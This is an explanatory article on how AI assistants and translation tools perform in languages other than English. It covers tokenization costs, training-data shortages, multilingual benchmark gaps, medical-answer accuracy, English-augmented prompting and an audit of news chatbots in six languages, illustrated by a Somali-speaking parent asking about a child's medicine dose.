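# Language barriers in AI assistants and translation tools for people who do not use English

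## What language has to do with using an AI tool

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, and companies offer these models in a hundred languages or more. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) describes them as systems that learn from very large datasets to predict and produce human-like text. The same models can do *machine translation*, which means any automatic translation, whether by a dedicated system such as Google Translate or by an assistant asked to translate a letter into Somali.

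AI assistants and translation tools work better in some languages than in others, and people who read only a language the tool handles less well often have no way to notice. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites one researcher's estimates that machine translation had more than a billion users in 2021 and that 99.97% of users are not professional translators.

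### One question about a child's medicine

Suppose a parent in Minneapolis speaks Somali, reads little English, and has a four-year-old with a fever. The label on the children's acetaminophen (paracetamol in most other countries) is in English, so the parent asks an AI assistant on a phone how much to give.

Language matters before the parent types anything. The *interface language* is the language of a tool's menus, notices, help pages and opening message. An assistant can answer in Somali while its buttons and the small warning that it makes mistakes stay in English, so the parent can read the answers but not the warning.

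The *prompt language* is the language the user writes a question in, here Somali. Software cuts the question into *tokens*, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes and generates. Common English words such as "medicine" tend to be one token, while the Somali *daawada* ("the medicine") may break into two or three. Providers charge by the token, so the same question can cost more in Somali or use up a free allowance sooner.

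The model then has to work out which drug the parent means, how old the child is and what the parent wants to know. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small, freely downloadable models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. When they did not refuse the Somali version, three of the four mostly produced text that was incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. These results give an idea of what failure at this step looks like, but they are poor evidence about how a current commercial assistant handles a question on fever, because all four models date from 2024 and the requests were designed to test refusals.

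A model can also produce a fact in English but fail to produce it in another language. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested this with questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English and four Nigerian languages. When asked in a Nigerian language, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 still produced nearly all the British and American facts they could produce in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 produced about a third of theirs. Somali was not tested, but the gap between models suggests that the quality of the parent's answers depends a good deal on which assistant they opened.

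Many assistants search the web before they reply. A search for children's doses in Somali will turn up few pages, while one in English will turn up many that the model must then translate. The pages may also come from the wrong country. British and American manufacturers sell the syrup at different strengths, so the right number of millilitres differs. Carpuat and colleagues call translation inside a larger task "covert" because the user may never learn that it happened.

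The *reply language* is the language in which the tool answers. It usually matches the prompt, though a question with a few English words in it may get an English reply. *Fluency* means that a text reads well, and *adequacy* means that a translation keeps the meaning of its source. Suppose the English page recommends a dose every six hours, but the Somali reply, in faultless grammar, recommends a dose six times a day. The reply is fluent but inadequate, because the child would get six doses a day instead of four.

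Fluent writing is weak evidence that a model knows even the grammar of a language. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical error, and asked more than 50 models to identify which sentences were correct. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linguists kept only sentences that had already fooled other models, so the score reflects performance on difficult cases rather than average performance. Still, the models erred more often by accepting incorrect sentences than by rejecting correct ones.

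The evidence does not show that AI models' medical answers are consistently better in larger languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 health questions in six languages, with two medical experts marking the answers in each language other than English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.52 in French. French came last even though far more text exists in French than in Swahili or Yoruba. Part of the difference may come from the marking, since there were so few questions and each language had different experts. An AI model marked the English answers, so their scores cannot serve as a baseline.

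Finally, the parent has to judge the reply. *Trust* is what a person believes about a tool, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A parent who thinks the assistant is probably right but rings a pharmacist anyway trusts it without relying on it. *Overreliance* means acting on output that is wrong, as when the parent gives the six doses. In the research that Carpuat and colleagues review, fluency errors lower people's trust more than adequacy errors do, even though adequacy errors can mislead them more. The parent may therefore worry more about a clumsy Somali sentence with the right dose than about a polished one with the wrong dose.

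One common check is *back-translation*, which means translating a translation back into the source language so that someone who reads only that language can compare the two versions. A pharmacist who doesn't know Somali might have her English instructions translated into Somali and then back into English. If "every six hours" returns as "six times a day", she knows something went wrong. If it returns intact, the Somali may still be wrong, because the second translation can repair a fault in the first. Burkert and colleagues note this old criticism but point to a finding that the quality of the round trip correlates with human ratings of the one-way translation. That supports using back-translation to compare systems over many sentences. It is less reliable for a single sentence on a label, and Carpuat and colleagues report an experiment in which it raised users' confidence in the translations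 they produced without improving them.

### Who is asking

The parent is one of the people who use a tool only in their own language. They depend on every step above but can check few of them. Many in the United States are described as having *limited English proficiency*, an administrative term for people who speak English less than very well. The term includes people who speak no English at all and people who can chat with a receptionist but have trouble following a doctor's explanation of a dose.

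Other people write to the tool in English although it is not their first language. Of the roughly 1.5 billion people who speak English, about three-quarters learned it as a second language. They are using the language the model supports best, but they may leave something important out of a question or miss a qualification in the answer. Some read the English text alongside a translation.

Bilingual people can ask about a tax form in English and a family quarrel in Somali. They may also ask the same question in both languages and compare the answers, which someone who speaks only one language cannot do. They also *code-switch*, moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence, as in "Can I give her the *daawo* before she eats?" In that sentence, English is the *matrix language*, which supplies the grammar, and Somali is the *embedded language*, which supplies the inserted word.

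The divisions are between kinds of use more than kinds of people. For example, a parent who writes to a school in careful English may still ask about a sick child in Somali.

### Where a model's languages come from

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token. A program feeds it a stretch of text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this teaches the model spelling and grammar, as well as many facts, since facts improve its predictions. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The largest languages get special attention at this stage too, according to Burkert and colleagues, who count ten that every major laboratory singles out for extra training and testing.

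A *high-resource language* has a lot of digital text for a model to learn from, and a *low-resource language* has little. The terms do not refer to the number of speakers. Burkert and colleagues list Tagalog, the main language of the Philippines, with about 80 million speakers and 0.010% of the pages in a large 2026 copy of the web. Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and 0.038% of the pages, so it has roughly 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog.

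Filipino has 80 million speakers but little text online, largely because Filipinos use English there. Elsewhere, people write in a second language to reach more customers, have no affordable connection, or talk in voice messages that web crawlers don't collect. Somali has about 24 million native speakers, but W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Somali for websites* puts it on less than 0.1% of sites. Swedish is on 0.5%, with fewer than half as many speakers. Somalia's government made the Latin alphabet the official script only in 1972, and about 41% of adults in the country could read and write in 2022.

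The label "low-resource" covers languages in different situations. A language with little text of its own can benefit from resembling a larger one. In *NaijaFacts*, Nigerian Pidgin had the fewest Wikipedia articles of the languages tested, about 1,600, yet models' performance dropped least when they were questioned in it, because so much of Pidgin resembles English. A language can also have a lot of one kind of text but little of another. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) cites a single Persian collection of 72.9 billion tokens, which is plenty for a model to learn to write Persian. But it finds a shortage of text that people have labelled for specialist fields, which developers need to train a system on medical Persian or test whether it works.

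### How much of the web is in English

About 19% of the world's people speak English, according to the World Bank. That figure is often cited alongside the claim that half the web is in English, which comes from counts like the one by W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology. In September 2026, W3Techs found English on 49.5% of the websites whose language it could identify.

The figure depends heavily on what one counts. *English@Web*, from the research group OBDILCI (Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet), sets out the main objection. W3Techs appears to give each website one language, so a site with English, French and Arabic versions counts as English. In June 2026, OBDILCI counted every language version of the million most visited sites, as its *MAIN PROJECT 2* describes. It found that 67.5% of the sites had an English version, but that sites had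 3.4 language versions on average, which leaves English with about 20% of pages. In an August 2026 crawl sample in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 35.9% of pages were in English alone and another 25.0% combined English with another language, so English's share depends on whether mixed pages count.

OBDILCI's figures also have weaknesses. Its program could not process nearly half of the sites on the list. OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) models the web as a whole and puts English at about 20%, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 3.8%. But the model assumes that the supply of pages in a language follows the number of its speakers who are online, so it could hardly have produced a share for Hindi as low as W3Techs's figure of under 0.1%.

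The share of Common Crawl's pages that are in English is probably the most useful number for judging what language models learn from. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages, and developers commonly train models on its copies. Mortazavi and colleagues report that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in its July 2026 crawl, about twice the share of people who speak English.

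Languages with a small share of the web still have few pages when a different method is used to count them. In OBDILCI's generous count, Tagalog rises to 0.30% of pages, thirty times its share in the crawl that Burkert and colleagues used. Albanian, with six or seven million speakers, has nearly as much, at 0.28%.

### Quality, trust and what happens to the person

Studies of language and AI measure three things that readers easily confuse: output quality, trust and outcomes. *Output quality* is how good the answer is, such as whether it gives the right dose of a medicine in clear Somali. Researchers often measure it with a *parallel benchmark*, a test with the same questions in every language. They might compare a model's scores on the same 500 medical questions in English and Somali. The size of the gap varies with the model, the language and the task. *Trust* is how much users believe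 the tool, which may lead them to rely on it, and measuring either takes a survey or an experiment with people. *Outcomes* are what happens afterwards, such as whether a child's fever comes down or the child gets too much of the drug.

A gap between language groups in answer quality, trust, reliance or outcomes does not prove a gap in the others. If an assistant answers worse in Somali than in English, Somali speakers may have noticed and stopped asking it about medicine. Trust can differ even when quality is the same, because people can judge the same translation differently depending on whether it is labeled as machine or human work. Two parents who rely equally on the same wrong answer can fare differently if one lives near a clinic where staff catch the mistake.

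A lower score also doesn't show whether someone is worse off for using the tool, because that depends on what they would have done without it. A mediocre Somali answer may still be better than an English label that the parent cannot read. Carpuat and colleagues count failing to use machine translation where it would help as a problem, alongside trusting it too much. They also cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in Britain, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. The survey shows that the practice is common, but not whether patients understood what staff told them, because it did not ask patients.

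## How far exam scores differ between languages, and why

MMLU-ProX is a version of the MMLU-Pro exam in 29 languages, from English and Spanish to Wolof and Zulu. The original is a difficult English test in subjects such as physics, law and psychology. According to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), each language has the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions with up to ten answer choices, so random guessing would score about 10%.

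*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one of the Zulu questions, which is about younger workers and job training. The options include that younger workers learn faster than older workers, prefer to take classes alone, and don't care about training. A model gets the mark by choosing the right letter, which it can do without being able to write a decent paragraph of Zulu.

For MMLU-ProX, software translated the questions and experts checked them for accuracy, consistent terms and cultural fit. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in more detail for its own benchmark, which has the same questions in 61 languages. GPT-4o translated each question, translated it back, and scored the match with the original from 1 to 5. Questions with low scores were translated again. GPT-4o also checked for stray English words and for questions whose answer might change with the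 culture. When a question failed in one language, the team removed it from all 61.

Human raters then checked samples of the translated questions in 15 languages. They rated how well the questions kept their original meaning on a five-point scale, giving the French ones 4.99 and the Japanese ones 4.10. A model may therefore score lower in Japanese partly because the exam was translated less accurately. None of the 15 languages is African, although models have scored lowest in African languages.

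*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) averaged the MMLU-ProX scores of 15 older models by region. The averages, now out of date, were 64.6% in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages.

### How much of the gap is left

In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reported results for the Chinese company's own new model and several competitors. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% on the English MMLU-Pro and averaged 83.7% over the 29 languages of MMLU-ProX. On the same two tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5% and 85.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.8% and 87.7%. The three older regional figures, weighted by number of languages, average about 58%, so the best models of early 2026 scored about 26 to 30 points higher than the older models did on average.

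An average difference of two to four points over 29 languages can include much larger differences in some of them. GPT-5.2's average loss of 3.7 points relative to English adds up to about 107 points over all 29 languages. If the whole loss fell evenly on the five African languages, the model would score about 21 points lower in each of them than in English. This is an extreme case, but the average doesn't rule it out.

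Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives newer models' scores by language. The scores come from Global-MMLU, which translates an older, easier exam into 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Spanish is a high-resource language, Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria and Benin, is low-resource, and Bengali and Swahili fall in between.

| Model | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
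|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On this exam the gap has almost closed for the strongest model, even in Yoruba. It is much wider for Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of the four.

The difference looks larger when one counts mistakes. Suppose Fable 5.2 answers 95% of the questions correctly in English, close to the 94.0% average over all 42 languages that Anthropic reported in September 2026 for the preceding model, Fable 5.1. It would then answer 93.6% correctly in Yoruba, and its mistakes would rise from 5 in 100 questions to 6.4. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% correctly in English, it would make 10 mistakes in 100 questions in English and nearly 22 in Yoruba. Anthropic ran all four models at their highest effort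 setting, which lets them reason at length before they answer. Someone with a quick question on a free service may get a smaller model, less reasoning or both.

Small models still score lower on MMLU-ProX in lower-resource languages. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave a shortened version of the exam to Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and had it answer without reasoning first. It got 37.8% right in a group of high-resource languages (English, French, Spanish and Hindi), 32.7% in Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, and 28.6% in Urdu and Yoruba.

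The pattern is similar in South-East Asia. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the region's low-resource languages. Scores fell much further for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. On the benchmark's translation task, where a lower score means fewer errors, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 3.5 in low-resource languages, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 14.8. Organisations that want to keep their data on their own computers, or cannot pay for a commercial service, often choose small open models.

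Gaps also remain in tasks that take many steps. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, such as searching through messages and filling in a form. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks at least once in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages, a gap of 9 points. It could often do a task in another language but not reliably, so the gap was wider on stricter measures, at 14 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when it had to succeed all three times.

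*LoWAgent* (2026) found gaps of a similar size when agents had to use websites in low-resource languages. GPT-6 Luna lost 15.6% in Urdu and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.6% in Amharic, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost between 1.5 and 7.3 points in the four languages. One likely reason agents lose more than models taking exams is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time finishes 90% of its tasks, but at 97% per step it finishes only 74%.

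### Too little text to learn from

The most obvious cause of the gap is the amount of training text in each language. A word that appears a million times in training changes the model far more than one that appears a hundred times. With few examples, a model may learn a word's most common meaning but miss its grammar, its rarer meanings and the facts people write about the thing it names.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) grouped languages by how much text they have and tested six families of open models on a linguistic task where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy rose with each group that had more text. The best model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, scored 98.9% in the languages with the most text. In languages with little or no text, all the models scored between 60% and 69%.

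The extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant lowered exam scores, especially in smaller languages. If developers do most of that training in larger languages, the model may lose some of the little it had learned of the others. Even TinyAya, a small model whose makers promise more equal support for languages, scored much higher in languages with plenty of training data.

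Larger models don't reliably narrow the gap between English and other languages. Han and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. From the 7-billion-parameter version to the 72-billion-parameter one, the gap narrowed from 37 to 29 points on a test of common sense, but widened from 15 to 19 points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The larger model also improved in English. Still, Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba shows that a model can do nearly as well on an exam in a language with little text as it does in English.

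### More tokens for the same sentence

Before training a model, developers decide which pieces of text will be tokens. A common method starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Software searches a large sample for the two neighbouring units that most often occur together, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 or 250,000 units. If the sample is mostly English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", then "the", and eventually nearly every common English word has its own token. Somali words are rarer in the sample, so most of them remain split into several tokens.

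Some scripts are at a disadvantage because their letters take up more bytes. An English letter takes up one byte and a Tamil letter three, so the software has to make several joins just to form whole Tamil letters.

The instruction "Give the medicine every six hours." takes seven tokens in English, one for each word and one for the full stop. The Somali version, *Sii daawada lixdii saacadoodba mar.*, is only one character longer, but a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) might split it into 15 tokens (S/ii/da/aw/ada/li/x/dii/sa/ac/ad/ood/ba/mar/.). The exact splits vary between models.

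In Tamil, the sentence is "ஆறு மணி நேரத்திற்கு ஒருமுறை மருந்து கொடுங்கள்." It has 46 characters, counting vowel signs, spaces and the full stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, averages 1.19 Tamil characters per token, so the sentence takes about 39 tokens. Google's Gemini averages 4.24 characters per token, so the same sentence takes about 11.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and its model can take into account at most 200,000 tokens of text at once, a limit called its *context window*.

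| Language | Tokens in the sentence | Cost of 10,000 such sentences | Sentences that fit in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | $0.70 | 28,600 |
| Somali | 15 | $1.50 | 13,300 |
| Tamil, at 4.24 characters per token | 11 | $1.10 | 18,200 |
| Tamil, at 1.19 characters per token | 39 | $3.90 | 5,100 |

Because the text takes 39 tokens in Tamil, a Tamil speaker pays more than five times as much as an English speaker for the same content and can fit less than a fifth as much into the model's context window. A long hospital letter may not fit, or the start of a conversation may drop out of the window sooner. Replies also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time.

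The two Tamil rows differ because of choices that developers made and can change. For Qwen3.5, Alibaba enlarged the vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens, and it reports that this made encoding 10% to 60% more efficient for most languages. A 60% gain would shorten a 39-token sentence to about 24 tokens.

How a tokenizer splits text may also affect the quality of answers. The Somali word *saacad* ("hour") is split into "sa", "ac" and "ad", which occur in many unrelated words and mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to combine them before it can work with the word's meaning. The English word "hours" reaches the model as a single piece.

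### Knowing a fact in one language only

A model may learn a fact in one language and still fail to produce it in another. Training on the English sentence "Acetaminophen can damage the liver" makes the model more likely to produce "liver" after similar English words. A Somali question about the same drug contains different tokens, so it leads to the same fact only if the model has also learned to treat the Somali and English words for the drug as near equivalents. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 failed in this way on the British and American facts in *NaijaFacts*.

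In *MuBench*, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 7 points lower in other languages than in English on a test of factual recall, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 28 points lower. On an exam of school and university subjects, Qwen2.5's gap was less than 10 points, but its English score was already close to what guessing would produce, so it had little room to drop.

*Parallel text*, which says the same thing in two languages, should help a model connect the two. Han and colleagues tested this by training six small models on English and Chinese, varying the share of each language and the amount of parallel text. Parallel text made the models more accurate and more likely to give the same answer in both languages. It helped most when one of the languages dominated the training text, as English does in practice.

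### Losing the answer on the way out

A model can also compute a correct answer internally but fail to give it in its reply. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which reworks the previous layer's output. Researchers can check after any layer which token the model would choose if it stopped there. Mitra and Agrawal summarise earlier studies in which the middle layers favoured English even when the prompt was in another language, and only later layers converted the result into the language of the reply.

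For the question about a child's fever, the middle layers might reach the correct answer, something close to "every six hours". The last layers would then have to put that into Somali, and could mistakenly produce the words for "six times a day".

Mitra and Agrawal's measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate at about the 19th of its 32 layers when the passage was in English, but at the last layer when it was in another language. The same pattern would appear if the model needed more layers to understand text in other languages. Exams are also a poor test for this fault, since the model only has to output the number or letter of an option.

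### Would the gap close if languages had equal treatment?

If these explanations are correct, much of the gap should disappear once a language has enough training text and a tokenizer that suits it, because none of them implies that Somali or Tamil is inherently harder to learn than English. The experiment with parallel text supports the explanation about training data, though it used very small models and two of the world's largest languages.

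Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a larger vocabulary than the company's previous top model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and a smaller gap between languages. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 7.2 points lower on MMLU-ProX than on the English exam, while Qwen3.5 scored 3.1 points lower. The change in segmentation may explain some of this improvement. But Alibaba also trained Qwen3.5 on new multilingual text and raised the number of languages it supports from 119 to 201, so the tokenizer may have had little to do with it. Testing this would require training the same model twice on the same text, once with each vocabulary.

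### What the exam misses

Errors in translating a test lower scores regardless of the ability of the model being tested. *OmnilingualGAIA2* checked this by having two models, Gemma and Qwen, translate the same agent tasks. Qwen's translations were worse, and both agents tested on them lost about the same amount. Part of any measured gap between languages therefore comes from translation errors, and that part is probably larger for small languages, where machine translation is weakest and reviewers are hardest to find.

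Translating an exam from the United States also leaves its American content in place. In *MuBench*, GPT-4o flagged about 2% of the translated questions from MMLU, the older exam behind Global-MMLU, as culture-specific. But a question about American contract law has the same correct answer in Zulu, so it would pass a filter that removes questions whose answers change with the culture. The comparison between languages is still fair, but the score is weak evidence of whether the model can help someone in Durban with a lease.

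Exams written in other countries avoid that problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, which tests knowledge of Indian culture and other subjects in ten Indian languages and English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 electrical and computer engineering questions in Persian and English. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored within five percentage points of their English result when tested in Persian.

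The totals were equal, but a model would often get a question right in one language and wrong in the other. This happened about equally often in both directions, so the differences cancelled out. A student asking a single question could still get a wrong answer because of the language they used. Engineering also uses many formulas that look the same in any language, so the gap between languages is probably smaller than in other subjects.

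Multiple-choice exams require no writing, so they can miss poor prose. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested writing by having models translate texts through a series of languages and back. An AI judge scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on series of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. Qwen3.5, which loses only three points on MMLU-ProX, scored 64.4 on the low-resource series and still came second. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 79.0 to 27.8. The method is harsh because early errors carry through to the end, but it requires models to write whole texts in low-resource languages.

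Models struggle with longer writing in general. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long texts in many languages, models did well at multiple-choice questions about words but much worse at filling in a missing paragraph, where they strayed from the topic or mixed up names. In *DeepSEA*, Gemini 3.7 Flash's summaries scored almost as high in low-resource languages (36.2) as in English (37.4). But that score counts how many short sequences of letters a summary shares with a reference summary, so leaving out the word "not" would barely lower it.

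### Health questions in four languages

Results can look different when a model has to write its answer, as an older study of health questions shows. Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported in 2024 that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology took more than 2,000 English questions of the kind the public asks about diseases, procedures and medicines, and translated them into Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. They put the questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and to MedAlpaca, a smaller model trained on medical texts.

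About 10% of GPT-3.5's English answers were unacceptable because they contradicted the reference answer, left out too much or were inappropriate. The figure was 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi. More than 67% of MedAlpaca's answers were irrelevant or contradictory in each of the three languages other than English. When asked in Hindi about the outlook for chronic kidney disease, MedAlpaca began a general answer and then kept repeating the phrase "at the last stage". It sometimes answered Chinese or Hindi questions in English.

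Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. They are also less precise than they look, because GPT-3.5 itself graded the answers and people checked only a portion of the grades. Mohit Chandra, one of the researchers, said that faulty translations of the questions into Chinese and Hindi may have caused some of the errors. Still, scores were lowest in Hindi by a wide margin, despite its hundreds of millions of speakers.

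In newer medical tests, the gap between languages depends on how the questions are asked. In the small comparison of written answers described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse in Swahili than in French. But *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* also tested 56 models on difficult multiple-choice questions in 12 languages and found wide gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, answered 81% correctly in its best language and 29% in its worst. Qwen3-8B, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computer, scored between 10% and 13% in three of the languages, about the same as guessing.

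### Adding English to the prompt

If a model handles English best, software could translate a user's question into English first, or give the model both versions. Mitra and Agrawal tested when these approaches work. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the short version of MMLU-ProX and on Belebele, in which a model answers a question about a passage. The models received the text in its original language, in English translation, or in both. The researchers also tried translating only part of the text, such as the question but not the passage.

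Qwen answered 46% of the questions in Urdu and Yoruba correctly from the original text and 85% from the English translation. Its low score on the original text came mainly from poor comprehension of the two languages, not from an inability to answer the questions. Given both versions, it scored 82%, slightly lower than with English alone.

Llama gained nothing from the English translations. In Urdu and Yoruba it scored 44% whether it was given the original text, the English version or both. In Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili it fell from 69% with the original text to 65% with English and 62% with both. Llama's scores on the English versions still ranged from 82% for the high-resource languages to 44% for Urdu and Yoruba. This is odd, because the original language should hardly matter once everything is in English, and for Qwen it didn't. If Qwen was given the same translations, poor translation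 can't explain Llama's results, so there may be a problem with how Llama handled the prompts.

On the MMLU-ProX questions, models usually scored highest when shown both the original question and its English translation. Qwen's score rose from 29% to 45% in Urdu and Yoruba, and Llama's from 23% to 34%. This may be because the English helps the model follow the question and the original lets it check doubtful parts of the translation.

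The researchers identified two situations in which translating into English hurts performance. If only the question is translated, the model has more trouble matching it to a passage that is still in, say, Yoruba. Showing the model both the original and the English translation of everything sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one, most often in low-resource languages.

Adding English to exam questions can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right. Researchers measure this with *expected calibration error*. They group a model's answers by how confident it was, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 80% confident about a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the difference for that group is 20 points. In Bengali, Afrikaans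 and Swahili, adding English raised Qwen's accuracy from 33% to 46%, but it also raised its calibration error from 14 to 22 points.

Mitra and Agrawal therefore propose adding English only where it is likely to help. Their system first runs the question in the user's language. It adds an English version if a small set of trial questions has shown that the model's confidence is unreliable in that situation, and it uses longer step-by-step reasoning only for the riskiest groups of questions. They report that this improved accuracy in low-resource languages by 25% to 37.7% and reduced calibration error by 3% to 6%.

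Adding an English translation can help users of small models most. Fable 5.2's exam score in Yoruba is already within 2% of its English score, so a translation could improve it only slightly and might introduce an error. The software also has to decide whether to add a translation, because a person who reads only Yoruba can neither write the English version nor check one written by a machine.

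## Chatbots questioned about the day's news in six regions

Chatbots have to search the web to answer questions about the day's news, because it is too recent to be in their training data. Their answers therefore depend on which pages they find and in which languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on such questions over 14 days in February 2026.

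Each day, researchers collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models being tested, used them to write 25 questions per service in the language of the stories. Each question had five possible answers. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed on VIP Road in Kanpur. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on, usually within a day of publication.

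Local journalists write the stories for each service, so the questions differed between languages. They are closer to what people ask about than a benchmark that uses the same questions in every language, but a low score in one language may partly reflect harder questions.

The table gives the percentage of questions each chatbot answered correctly.

| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
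|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

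Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The other five averages were within 2.4 points of one another, so asking in a language other than English generally made little difference. The Hindi result was not due to one weak model. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, leaves out GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and still reports error rates of about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere.

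Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. But when the researchers compared only questions on education, Hindi still came last.

The scores also overstate how well the chatbots would do in ordinary use, because a model can rule out some of the five options or guess. On one later day, 6 April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, and the lower figure is a better guide to what someone typing a question would get. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, but that is a difference of only eight answers out of 25.

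### Finding the right page

An assistant with web search turns the user's question into search queries, receives a list of pages, chooses among them and writes a reply. Any of these steps can put a person who asks in Hindi at a disadvantage. The assistant may search in English, the search engine may index few Hindi pages or rank them low, and the assistant may choose an English page from the list.

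Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. It had found the right page and misread it in only 3.3%. Most of the remaining errors were answers in an unusable format or cases where the chatbot overrode what it had found. The three models all chose the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the chatbots failed to find the right page far more often than they misread it.

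The audit marks an answer wrong when it differs from the BBC article, so some of the errors it counts are disagreements between sources. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for the figure in Hindi, it answered 10%, which it had read correctly from an English-language shipping site. That answer may not have been wrong, since the question did not mention the BBC and other English sources give 10% to 12%.

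In other cases the chatbot found the right figure but answered with another. One question, in French, was how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered from 1813. Grok 4 consulted only English sources. These listed a grant of 5 acres (2.02 hectares, the correct answer) and an additional grant of 350 acres, and Grok 4 answered with the larger. A French article might have made clear which figure was correct, but the right answer was already among its results.

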